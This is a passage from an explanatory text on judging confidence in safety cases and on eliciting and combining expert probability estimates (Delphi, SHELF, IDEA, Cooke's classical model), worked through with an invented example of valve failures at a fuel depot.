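In one example, Graydon and Holloway started with an argument that a system was safe because its developers had dealt with 21 hazards. When they changed the evidence about one hazard from strongly favourable to strongly unfavourable, the calculated support for the top claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards masked the bad. They then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence about it, and the support fell to 0.08. An analyst could make the same system look acceptable or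 unacceptable by dividing the hazards differently.

Another method included the analyst's confidence that the hazard list was complete. Lowering that confidence from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced the calculated confidence in safety only from 90% to 86%. A third method scored a hazard log partly on whether different people had written and checked it and whether there was information about their competence. A log could therefore get an excellent score even if that information showed that both people were incompetent.

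These examples show that the methods can go badly wrong, but not how often they would in normal use, since a method might fail only on extreme arguments. Graydon and Holloway accept this, but place the burden of proof on the proposers, who had offered very little evidence. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed short arguments. The method's results differed from theirs by about one category on a five-point scale, roughly as much as a student's own answers varied when they repeated an assessment. But the researchers had used the same data to set up the method, and agreement with students does not make an assessment correct. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but they had only seen a presentation of it.

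Supporters of a more modest approach would use numbers only after reviewers have judged the argument sound. In *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, the doubt about the top claim is normally the sum of the doubts about all the evidence. Twenty pieces of evidence with a 1% doubt each would give a total doubt of 20%. Under this rule, an analyst who is 99.9% sure that the hazard list is incomplete could not have 86% confidence in the top claim, because the total doubt is never less than any one of its parts.

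The sum still depends on how people divide the hazards, unless they also divide their doubt. Someone who assigns 1% doubt to one broad hazard may well assign 1% to each of five narrower ones. The slides on this approach recommend using the numbers to compare arguments and find their weak parts, not to make the overall decision. That limit is reasonable because a reviewer who learns that most of the doubt comes from one ignition estimate knows where to look next, even if the total is wrong.

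Graydon and Holloway suggest several ways to test whether a method measures confidence. Different people who apply it to the same argument should get similar answers, and so should people who apply it to different but acceptable arguments about the same system. Over many systems, higher calculated confidence should go with fewer accidents. Comparing confidence with accidents would be slow, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential, but a regulator could check whether different people get similar answers by giving a few assessors the same safety case.

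## How structured elicitation is carried out

When a safety case gives 0.01 as the chance that a valve fails, readers often can't tell what question the expert answered, what evidence the expert had or how sure the expert was. Structured elicitation records all of this. Its organisers also try to prevent common errors while the experts are still forming their estimates.

Suppose a fuel company will fit a new model of shut-off valve to 400 tanks and wants to know how many of the valves will fail in the first year. The model has no service record, so the company convenes a panel of experts. Three of the best-known published protocols for running such a panel are Delphi, SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework) and IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). They share most of their early steps.

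### Preparing the question and the panel

A measurable question, such as "How many of the 400 valves will fail to close within 60 seconds in at least one monthly test next year?", has an answer that can be checked, unlike "How reliable is the new valve?" It also stops experts from giving different numbers merely because they understood the words differently. Even careful organisers can write an ambiguous question. Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues (2020, *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*) studied aircraft losses for the Australian Department of Defence. They learned only from the experts' discussion that one question had two equally valid meanings, and they had to split it.

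The answer may also depend on decisions that nobody has made yet. Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006), in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, point out that a failure rate depends on how people build, use and maintain the equipment, and that it does not always make sense to attach probabilities to those choices. If the company has not decided how often to service the valves, it should ask the experts about each schedule separately so that they do not have to guess what the managers will do.

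The organisers then choose the panel. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) reports that neither credentials nor colleagues' recommendations predict how well someone judges uncertain quantities. Organisers therefore look for people with varied backgrounds, which limits the effect of gaps in any one person's experience. The valve panel might include a maintenance technician, a tank operator, a corrosion specialist, a reliability analyst and an engineer from the manufacturer. The organisers should record that engineer's interest in the answer.

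Simulations and experiments suggest that five to twelve experts are enough for a fairly stable average. With fewer than five, one extreme answer can change the result a lot, and beyond twelve each extra person adds little. Nobody knows how diverse a panel needs to be. For panels that will meet, *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) advises against inviting anyone who would naturally defer to another member.

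The protocols differ on when experts should see the evidence. In SHELF, everyone reads a dossier of test results and other relevant records before giving an estimate. This counters availability bias, since a technician who repaired a jammed valve last week may otherwise give that failure too much weight. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018) prefer to hold back background material until after the first estimates, because it can cause anchoring. If the dossier shows that 12 of the old valves failed last year, all five experts may start from 12.

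*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a 2025 paper that applies IDEA to the risks of AI systems, departs from that advice and gives experts the background information first. For a new valve, the old model's record is probably too useful to withhold, but the organisers could reduce anchoring by including records for several models.

Before answering the real questions, the experts practise on questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, such as next week's weather. This at least prevents misunderstandings. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried a version of Delphi that asks for probabilities, it emailed the experts detailed instructions. According to O'Hagan, the experts' answers showed that they had either not read the instructions or not fully understood them. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*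 (2025), a review of elicitations for clinical trials, likewise warns that experts who fill in a questionnaire without a statistician's help quite often answer on the wrong scale. It is less clear whether training improves the estimates. Hanea and colleagues found no formal study showing that training and feedback work in structured protocols, apart from some research on undergraduates.

### Asking for the numbers

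Each expert first answers privately. Once a senior engineer has said "about ten", a junior colleague may not want to say "thirty".

The organisers should also avoid suggesting numbers. O'Hagan asked roughly 180 people on training courses about the number of Muslims counted in England and Wales in the 2011 census. Half gave the probability that the number was above 8 million, then the probability that it was above 2 million. The other half answered the same questions in reverse order. Those who saw 8 million first gave higher probabilities on both questions.

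In SHELF, the numbers therefore come from the expert. For the valves, the conversation might go as follows:

- The expert names a range outside which the answer would be very surprising, say 2 to 60 failures. The facilitator, who runs the session, asks the expert to imagine hearing that 65 valves had failed. If the expert would believe this, the range is too narrow.
- The expert chooses a median, say 12, so that the true number is equally likely to be above or below it.
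- The expert divides each half again, say at 7 and 20. The answer should then be equally likely to fall below 7, between 7 and 12, between 12 and 20, or above 20.

Asking for the range first encourages the expert to consider extreme outcomes before giving a best estimate, which should reduce overconfidence. Hu and Simmons (2023) cite an experiment in which people who gave the two ends of a range separately were slightly less overconfident than people who gave the whole range at once. Many organisers also believe that thinking about the ends improves the best estimate. Hanea and colleagues call this a sensible but insufficiently tested intuition.

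Other protocols use the median with fixed quantiles further out, typically the 5th and 95th percentiles. The expert first gives a failure count that the true count has a 5% chance of falling below, then the median, then a count that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. O'Hagan doubts that people can judge such small probabilities. In another exercise, people on a training course planned a taxi journey to Heathrow. One group began by giving a time they were 95% confident of not exceeding, and the other began with a time they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes, so the first group seems to have treated "95%" as meaning "very likely". The sample was small, but the result supports SHELF's reliance on the median and quartiles.

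Once the expert has answered, software fits a smooth curve to the numbers, and the facilitator should read some of the curve's values back to the expert. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation of Prior Information for Use in Acceptance Sampling* (Hicks, Colson and colleagues, 2025) includes a worked example with an error that this step would have caught. An analyst judged the median number of faulty items to be 13 per 1,000, with quartiles of 5 and 27. The published curve fits these judgements if its scale ends at 0.1, but Hicks and colleagues give the end as 1 and use that version to choose a sample size. The median in their calculation is therefore about 13% instead of 1.3%. A facilitator could have exposed the error by asking the analyst whether half of all batches would be more than 13% faulty.

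### The four-step question

Many experts find quantiles unnatural. In IDEA, they usually answer four plainer questions: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best estimate, and how confident they are that the range contains the truth. Because each expert chooses a different confidence, the analyst rescales the ranges to a common level. If L, B and U are the lowest, best and highest values, C is the stated confidence and S is the common level, the new limits are

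lower = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose the technician says that between 4 and 20 valves will fail, probably 10, and is 70% confident in the range. The 90% range is then

10 − (10 − 4) × 0.9/0.7 ≈ 2.3

10 + (20 − 10) × 0.9/0.7 ≈ 22.9

Two of the other experts disagree with the technician:

| Expert | Lowest | Best | Highest | Confidence | Range rescaled to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
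| Technician | 4 | 10 | 20 | 70% | 2.3 to 22.9 |
| Manufacturer's engineer | 1 | 4 | 20 | 60% | 0 to 28 |
| Corrosion specialist | 15 | 30 | 50 | 95% | 15.8 to 48.9 |

The formula gives −0.5 for the engineer's lower limit, which the analyst replaces with zero.

There is some evidence that it helps to ask for a confidence level and then change it. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) reports three small studies of epidemiologists, ecologists and other experts, in which 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time. The experts were still overconfident, but much less so than in earlier research. In two of the studies, the four-step form reduced overconfidence more than a three-point form did, though the data are compatible with anything from a negligible advantage to a very large one.

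The rescaling is crude. If the technician's belief follows a bell curve, widening a 70% range by a factor of 0.9/0.7 to get a 90% range gives one with only about an 82% chance of containing the truth. Hemming and colleagues use the formula mainly so that experts can compare their answers during the discussion. They tell experts to change any rescaled range that does not match what they believe, which is important if someone will later use the ranges in a risk calculation.

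### Discussion, revision and the record

The experts now see one another's estimates, usually without names or under code names. The corrosion specialist might explain that a new fuel additive makes the valve's rubber seals swell, and the manufacturer's engineer might reply that the new model has different seals. The facilitator encourages quiet members to speak, stops people from repeating themselves and asks what could make the answer very high or very low. This helps limit groupthink, in which people avoid ideas the group may not accept and become too sure of the view they share.

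In an example from Hemming and colleagues, discussion sharply reduced a panel's average estimate of the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. At first, all but one of the experts gave a best estimate of 0.5 or less, but the remaining expert's figure was so high that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, only three experts changed their answers, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. This is a single case from a guide that recommends the method. The median would have been much less sensitive to the outlier, but the discussion let the panel find out whether the unusual expert had a good reason.

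In IDEA, the experts then answer again in private, so nobody has to concede a point in public. Hanea and colleagues report that people tend to stay close to their first answers unless they hear a good reason to change them. This limits conformity, but it can also leave a mistaken first estimate uncorrected.

Finally, the organisers record the question, the evidence, both sets of estimates and the reasons behind them. O'Hagan admits that the record of one workshop was incomplete. The group had given a certain outcome a probability of 0.2, although only one expert had initially put it below 0.25. The facilitator had challenged this and the experts had given their reasons, but the record included neither, so a reader could reasonably suspect groupthink.

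Many organisations record far less than that. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes a review of 25 company submissions to the British body that assesses new medicines. Experts had supplied figures for 23 of them, but only four included specific detail on the method. Regulators may come to expect more. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), a commentary on draft American guidance, calls for careful control of bias, a transparent record, and a check on whether a trial's conclusions would hold under different expert estimates.

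### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA as complete procedures

Delphi is the oldest of the three methods. The experts never meet. They answer a questionnaire, receive an anonymous summary of the group's answers and answer again, sometimes for several rounds. Anonymity protects junior experts from pressure by senior ones. But the corrosion specialist may learn from the summary that everyone else chose a lower number, without learning why, and may lower their own estimate merely to conform.

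Classic Delphi ends when the panel agrees, but there is no standard definition of agreement. According to Soares and colleagues, organisers have used thresholds from 51% to 80%. Someone who picks the threshold after seeing the answers can often report a consensus, so *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends fixing the stopping rule in advance. It also warns that a Delphi study supports a claim about what experts agree on and "nothing stronger". The European Food Safety Authority's version needs no agreement threshold because it fixes the number of rounds and averages the final distributions. In a recent variant, *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models play all the experts and the mediator. This makes the exercise easy to repeat, but if one model plays every expert, the panel may share that model's errors.

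SHELF ends with a single distribution that the whole group agrees on. Experts seldom come to believe exactly the same thing, so the facilitator asks them to consider what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after seeing every estimate and hearing the whole discussion. The observer would see some merit in each expert's view but give more weight to the better arguments. The corrosion specialist can therefore accept 14 as the observer's median while still privately expecting 25.

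At this stage, the facilitator often changes the type of question. If asked for the observer's median, the valve panel would probably negotiate a compromise between their own medians. The facilitator might instead ask what probability the observer would give to more than 10 valves failing, then more than 16, then more than 25. These numbers could have anchored the experts' estimates earlier, but by now the experts have heard many others.

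O'Hagan reports that experts have always managed to agree on the observer's distribution. This makes the method practical but is little evidence of accuracy, since people may find it easier to compromise for an imaginary person. Soares and colleagues warn that seeking consensus can make the final range too narrow. The facilitator can check for this by comparing the group's range with the spread of the private estimates. If the private medians ran from 4 to 30 and the group is now almost certain that the answer lies between 10 and 15, something in the discussion should explain the narrower range.

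IDEA combines Delphi's private answers with SHELF's open discussion. The experts do not have to agree, and an analyst calculates the final result from their second set of estimates.

| | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Anonymous summaries only | Discussion, preferably face to face | Discussion in person or remotely |
| Rounds | Two or more | One private, one as a group | Two private |
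| Consensus | Sought in the classic version, not in the European one | Yes, on the observer's view | No |
| Who forms the final distribution | Analyst, by averaging (European version) | The experts, with a facilitator | Analyst, by averaging, if the study needs a distribution |

A fourth protocol, the classical model, has no discussion and weights experts by their scores on calibration questions.

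A protocol's name doesn't reliably show what the experts did. Soares and colleagues list a lack of interaction as a weakness of IDEA, although Hemming and colleagues treat discussion as one of its main steps. O'Hagan agrees with Hanea and colleagues that nobody has compared the leading protocols in a large enough experiment to say which is best, so the choice depends mostly on the purpose. Soares and colleagues suggest that consensus may suit subjects with little evidence, where experts can learn from one another, but that it may hide useful disagreement if the organisers are deciding whether to pay for more research. The valve company is in both situations, so it could run IDEA, which lets the experts learn from one another and keeps their disagreement visible.

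### Splitting a question into parts

Splitting a question helps most when someone already knows part of the answer. In 2014, O'Hagan ran a workshop to help forecast how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over in Britain would have in 2035. The total was the product of the illness rate in 2012, the change in that rate and the future population. Good data existed for the 2012 rate and the future population, so the panel had to estimate only the change. The valve company could similarly use its delivery schedule to find how many times each valve will close, and ask the experts only how often a closure fails. The ammonia-store teams could have done the same with the pipe's hours of use.

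If nobody has data on any of the parts, splitting may not help. Suppose an expert's estimates of three quantities are typically wrong by factors of f₁, f₂ and f₃. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the product is a factor of

e^√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)²)

If the estimate of each of the three parts is typically wrong by a factor of 3, and the errors are independent, the combined estimate is typically wrong by a factor of about 6.7. Splitting is then worthwhile if the expert's direct estimate would typically be wrong by a factor of 10, but not if it would be wrong by a factor of 5. If the expert is too optimistic about all three parts by a factor of 3, the errors multiply to a factor of 27.

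The parts may also depend on each other. If dirty fuel jams one valve, it will probably jam others, so the company can't treat their failures as independent. The experts would have to say how their estimate for one quantity would change if they learned the value of another. O'Hagan considers such questions noticeably harder, and notes that there is almost no research on which versions of them people answer most reliably.

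Dividing the possible answers into categories can cause a different error, because people tend to spread probability too evenly among them. O'Hagan asked people on a course how many medals China would win at the next Olympics. Those who saw "less than 60" as a single category gave it an average probability of 0.077, while those who saw it divided into "between 50 and 59" and "less than 50" gave the two a total of 0.104. The sample was small, but the result agrees with the fault-tree experiment in which a cause seemed more important after researchers divided it into two branches. O'Hagan's result is also a reason to be cautious about a popular format in which experts place counters in bins to show how likely each range of values is.

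Every extra part also adds a question, and elicitation is slow. Hemming and colleagues allow between two weeks and four months for preparation, then two to six weeks for 20 to 30 questions. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (2025) quotes British government guidance that describes formal elicitation as "costly in time and resource". A company with a large fault tree therefore has to choose which inputs to put to a panel.

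The European Food Safety Authority suggests making a rough estimate of every input, with a likely range, then moving each input to the ends of its range to see how much the final answer changes. In the depot example, the chance that the operator miscalculates the room in the tank would be one of the inputs that change the answer most.

### Hazards that nobody asks about

A panel estimates the quantities on the organisers' list. Hanea and colleagues assume that someone has defined the problem, modelled it and identified the variables before the elicitation begins. If the hazard analysts overlooked deliveries to the wrong tank, better questions, training and discussion about the valves would not correct that omission.

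Bedford and colleagues distinguish between asking engineers how a design could fail and asking how often it will. They argue that the first task is a larger part of design work than of conventional risk assessment, where most elicitation methods originated. Panel members may still bring up a new hazard by chance. A technician might mention, for example, that crews sometimes wedge a valve open during maintenance. The organisers should refer this to the hazard analysts, because if they only widened the range for valve failures, nobody would know to stop the practice.

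## How estimates from several experts are combined

The valve company's experts have each privately estimated how many of the 400 valves will fail in the first year. The technician expects 10 failures, the manufacturer's engineer 4 and the corrosion specialist 30. The company can use one expert's estimate, calculate an average, or ask the experts to talk until they agree.

### Why averaging helps

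Suppose 12 valves fail. The experts' errors are 2, 8 and 18, or 9.3 on average. The average of their estimates is 14.7, which is off by 2.7, because some estimates were too low and another was too high. Larrick and Soll (2006) call this bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*. They found that many people wrongly expect an average to be no more accurate than the average judge. The technician's estimate was slightly more accurate than the average estimate, but the company could not have known beforehand whose estimate would be closest.

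If 40 valves fail, all three estimates are too low. Their average error is 25.3, and the average estimate is also wrong by 25.3, so averaging makes no difference. Rae and Alexander explain that the error of an average is never larger than the expected error of an expert picked at random. When every expert on a panel errs in the same direction, the company would do better to use the most accurate expert's estimate, but nobody can tell in advance that this has happened. Guessing at a correction could make the error much larger.

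Yaniv and colleagues (2012) divide an estimate into the true value, a random error and a constant bias. Averaging reduces only the random error, so a tenth expert adds very little if all ten took their failure rate from the same table and therefore share any bias in it.

Including weaker experts in an average can improve it, because they may know something the others don't. They also add noise, and as more of them join, the noise eventually outweighs the knowledge. Rae and Alexander describe an analysis of online fantasy football in which larger groups predicted better up to a certain size and then got worse.

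### Arithmetic and geometric averages

With probabilities, the kind of average can matter as much as the choice of experts. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 100,000 a year and another at 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic average adds the two and halves the total:

(0.00001 + 0.001) / 2 ≈ 0.0005, or about 1 in 2,000

The geometric average multiplies them and takes the square root:

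√(0.00001 × 0.001) = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

When two experts' estimates differ widely, the arithmetic average depends almost entirely on the more pessimistic one. If one expert estimates a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in a billion, the arithmetic average is about 1 in 2,000 and the geometric average is 1 in a million. If the more optimistic expert estimates zero, the geometric average is zero whatever the other expert estimates.

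The choice of average can determine whether a safeguard is judged good enough. Suppose the invented depot's shut-off is allowed to fail on at most 0.0035 of demands, and two experts estimate 0.0005 and 0.02. The geometric average of their estimates is 0.0032, which is within the limit, but the arithmetic average is 0.010, which exceeds it.

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic average, using the example of two experts who put the probability of an event at 1% and 10%. Someone who trusts both experts but doesn't know which to believe should give each an even chance of being right, which makes the probability 5.5%. Averaging the odds geometrically gives 3.2%. The argument is good if the experts hold rival theories, for example about whether a fuel additive attacks the valve's seals. The geometric average makes more sense if the experts are like instruments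 measuring the same quantity, each as likely to read ten times too high as ten times too low.

Each rule also has a mathematical defect. Geometric averaging, for example, can change a probability that the experts agree on. Suppose two experts each give a valve a 10% chance of failing, but one attributes 9 percentage points to the seal and 1 to the spring, and the other does the reverse. The geometric averages are 3% for each cause and 90% for no failure. These add up to 96%, so the analyst scales them up to total 100%, which makes the chance of failure 6.25%. Arithmetic averaging keeps it at 10%.

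Arithmetic averaging gives inconsistent results when new evidence arrives, because the answer depends on whether the analyst averages the experts' probabilities before or after updating them. Suppose two experts put the chance that a batch of valves is defective at 10% and 50%, and a valve from the batch then fails a test, a result four times as likely if the batch is defective. Updating each estimate and then averaging gives 55%, while averaging first and then updating gives 63%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 57% in either order.

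According to *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, the statistician Simon French reported that no fixed rule for combining estimates can satisfy two reasonable consistency requirements. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), likewise conclude that no single rule suits every occasion. An analyst should therefore choose the rule before seeing the estimates, since they could otherwise pick whichever rule gives the desired SIL.

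### Averaging distributions or averaging quantiles

When experts give a range as well as a best estimate, the analyst must also choose how to combine the ranges. Suppose two experts are each fairly sure how many valves will fail, but disagree completely. The table shows the case where each expert's beliefs follow a bell curve.

| | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 5 | 10 | 15 |
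| Second expert | 35 | 40 | 45 |
| Average of the quantiles | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Average of the distributions | 6 | 25 | 44 |

The analyst can average the quantiles by averaging the two experts' values for each one. The result has a single peak at 25 and a 90% range of 20 to 30, which both experts had practically ruled out. The analyst can instead average the distributions by averaging the probabilities the experts give to each possible number of failures. This produces a curve with two peaks, around 10 and 40.

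Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, shows why the results differ so much. For two experts with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², the average of the distributions has variance

(σ₁² + σ₂²)/2 + (μ₁ − μ₂)²/4

When the experts' probability distributions are averaged, the variance of the result is the average of their variances plus a term that grows as their means move apart. Averaging their quantiles instead leaves out that second term, and the resulting variance is never more than the average of the experts' variances. The quantile average is therefore just as narrow when the experts are far apart as when they agree. An organiser can easily average quantiles by accident, by averaging the "low", "best" and "high" columns of a spreadsheet.

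A narrower combined distribution is sometimes better. Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that both methods give the same mean and that averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) proves that if every expert's uncertainty is about right, averaging their probabilities gives a distribution that is too wide. If the experts are overconfident, the extra width can compensate.

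Overconfidence seems to be usual in expert panels. Cooke compared quantile averaging with equally weighted averaging of distributions on 49 panels that had answered questions with known answers. A standard test at the 5% level would reject the quantile average as statistically inaccurate in 28 panels, and the average of distributions in only 2. About three-quarters of the 530 individual experts would fail the same test. The result may differ for forecasts from statistical models. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites work in which quantile averaging did better when the individual forecasts had large biases. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a compromise between the two methods. For a safety case, the average of distributions seems the better default because it does not hide disagreement between experts.

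### The classical model: scoring accuracy

All these averages can give some experts more weight than others. The best-known way of setting the weights is the mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes the method and its use in 45 panels.

Each expert gives a 5%, 50% and 95% quantile for every question, including the calibration questions. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, the true value should fall in each outer interval 5% of the time and in each inner one 45% of the time. For ten questions, the expected counts are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5.

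The analyst counts how many true values fell in each interval and calculates

statistic = 2 × sum over the four intervals of [count × ln(count / expected count)]

An empty interval adds nothing. For an expert with counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1, this gives

2 × [1 × ln(1/0.5) + 4 × ln(4/4.5) + 4 × ln(4/4.5) + 1 × ln(1/0.5)] ≈ 0.89

The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large. The analyst calculates it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only an approximation with so few questions.

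| Expert | Below 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% | Statistic | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 21.1 | 0.0001 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3.7 | 0.30 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 16.0 | 0.001 |

Expert B was badly overconfident. Seven of the ten true values fell outside B's ranges, when only about one should have. Expert D's ranges contained every true value, but D's medians were always too high, which lowered D's score.

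Luck can make a large difference to an expert's score. A and C each missed twice, but A scored 0.83 and C scored 0.30 because A missed once on each side and C missed twice on the same side. Even perfectly calibrated experts would get scores spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. This difference on ten questions is therefore poor evidence that A is better calibrated than C, but B's score of 0.0001 would be very hard to explain by bad luck.

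The score also does not depend on how far the true value falls outside an expert's range. An expert whose upper limit is 20 gets the same score whether 21 valves fail or 400.

### The classical model: information and weights

An expert could score well for accuracy with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also measures how concentrated the distributions are. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, if known, then usually extends it by 10% at each end. If pₖ is the probability of an expert's interval k and rₖ is the fraction of the whole range that it covers, the information for that question is

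sum over the four intervals of [pₖ × ln(pₖ / rₖ)]

The information score is the average over all the questions. An expert who spreads the probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert whose quantiles are 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one whose quantiles are 49, 50 and 51 scores 3.2. The second expert's range is one-twentieth as wide, but the score is only about six times as high.

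The weight is the product of the two scores. Multiplying them means that an expert needs both, since a high score on one cannot make up for a score near zero on the other. Accuracy dominates the product because it can vary by a factor of thousands, while information usually varies by much less. Suppose expert A gives the wide ranges and expert B the narrow ones on every question:

| Expert | Accuracy | Information | Product | Share of the weight |
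|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 99.93% |
| B | 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.0003 | 0.07% |

Cooke and Goossens intended information to separate only experts who are about equally accurate, so that nobody can gain influence by sounding precise.

The last element is a cut-off accuracy score, below which an expert gets no weight. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) explains that the cut-off is necessary for a proof that, over many questions, experts maximise their expected weight only by stating what they believe. The proof does not determine the cut-off's value, so the analyst tries several. For each value, the analyst averages the remaining experts' distributions using their weights, then scores the result on the calibration questions as if it were another expert. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the highest product of accuracy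 and information.

The accuracy cut-off often removes most of the panel. In 15 of the 45 panels, a single expert got all the weight. In one of these, three portfolio managers and two risk analysts forecast Dutch office rents. Their accuracy scores were 0.33, 0.15, 0.02, 0.004 and 0.00006, and the first manager's forecasts became the panel's answer. Combining the first and third managers' forecasts would have scored better, but a cut-off low enough to include the third manager would also have included the second. Cooke says that experts without weight are not "rejected", because a smaller group already captures what they know. But a hazard analyst may want to keep a minority view about a failure that the calibration questions did not cover.

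### Choosing the calibration questions

The quality of the weights depends on the calibration questions. Hanea and Nane (2021) say in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that one of the model's main assumptions is that experts who do well on the calibration questions will do well on the real ones. They prefer calibration questions that ask for predictions in the same field, with answers that will arrive soon after the elicitation, such as figures in an official report due next month. The valve company could ask how many valves of the old model will fail their next tests at other depots. Questions about past data are a common substitute. General-knowledge questions are a poor substitute, since Cooke and Goossens cite evidence that performance on them does not predict performance in an expert's own field.

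The format of the calibration questions matters too. In the Australian aircraft study, Hemming and colleagues sent out ten calibration questions whose answers were ratios, and only then noticed that the answers to the real questions were numbers of aircraft. They had to add five calibration questions in that format.

Rae and Alexander report an argument by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that calibration questions mainly test skill at describing probabilities, so someone who knows a lot about uncertainty but little about valves could be given more weight than a valve specialist. Cooke replied that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that there is no reason to think calibration on the test questions fails to carry over to the real ones.

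The accuracy score also assumes that the answers to the calibration questions are independent. If all ten questions concern valve failures in the same unusually cold winter, every expert may be wrong ten times for one reason. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations in which a test meant to reject 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real social science studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

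A simple correction is to multiply the statistic by the effective number of questions divided by the actual number. If expert B's ten questions were equivalent to five independent ones, B's accuracy score would rise from 0.0001 to 0.014. A's would rise only from 0.83 to 0.93, so A's score would be about 65 times B's instead of about 8,000 times. Calleo estimated that plausible corrections would move more than 5% of the weight between experts in 29 to 44% of 45 published studies. It is hard to know how dependent the questions are, and Calleo found that conclusions about individual experts changed with the assumptions made about this dependence.

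### Agreement by discussion

The experts can instead combine their knowledge themselves, as they do in SHELF. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes SHELF as the most widely used method of this kind and the classical model as the most widely used mathematical method.

Discussion among experts can correct an error that averaging can't, as when the manufacturer's engineer tells the others that the new valve has different seals. But it can also spread an error. If a respected specialist persuades the others of a wrong failure rate, their estimates will err in the same direction, and averaging them won't remove the error.

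Whether discussion improves a group's estimate depends on whether being right makes people more persuasive. Rae and Alexander contrast risk estimates with riddles, whose answer is obvious once someone says it. Nobody can recognise the correct frequency of tank explosions in that way. In matters of pure judgement, groups tend to settle on the majority's view. A minority has a better chance of persuading the others if it can show why it is right, but it may still fail, since wrong solutions to probability puzzles are often more convincing than correct ones. Following the most confident member works when most people know the answer, but when most are wrong, the least confident member is more likely to be right.

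Discussion also carries the risks that elicitation protocols try to limit, such as experts deferring to senior colleagues or becoming overconfident because they seek agreement. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* adds that two or more like-minded people can dominate a group even if no single member does.

Cooke and Goossens use the term "rational consensus" for a different kind of agreement, in which the experts and the client agree on the method of combination before anyone knows the result. Nobody has to personally believe the result, but anyone who later objects to it must show what is wrong with the method. Agreeing in advance makes it harder to reject a result simply because it is unwelcome, but it does not ensure that the method is good.

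*Expert Knowledge Elicitation* raises the question of whose beliefs a combined probability distribution represents. The distribution may not match any one expert's belief, whether it is a mathematical average or a negotiated compromise. A company can still use it to summarise what the experts know, provided that the safety case shows the individual estimates beside it.

Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, note that a process can have both mathematical and behavioural parts, and that no single process is best in all circumstances. IDEA, for example, uses discussion followed by averaging.

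### Fuzzy logic, neural networks and other complicated methods

Many safety papers propose more elaborate ways to process expert opinions. In a typical fuzzy method, experts choose words such as "unlikely", the analyst turns each word into a range of numbers, each with a degree of membership, and a formula combines the ranges into a single figure. Other methods use neural networks, Bayesian networks or the analytic hierarchy process, which derives priorities by comparing items two at a time.

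In 2017, Rae and Alexander found no evidence that any of these methods forecasts risk better than a simple average. They cite a review that found more than thirty papers that used Bayesian networks with expert opinions to estimate the risk of maritime accidents. Most of the papers suggested that the method was more objective and less biased, but none showed that it was more accurate. A paper on the analytic hierarchy process reported that the process made managers "feel more confident", which is a drawback if the estimates are no better.

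Analysts have reasonable grounds for doing more than averaging. Experts know things that a single final number leaves out, and a Bayesian network can combine their views on each part of a problem. Rae and Alexander also cite research in which averaged probabilities became more accurate after the researchers moved them closer to 0% or 100%, partly because people who are unsure tend to stay near the middle. Safety analysts should be wary of copying this adjustment, since it would reduce an already low accident estimate, and too few accidents would occur to show whether the lower figure was right.

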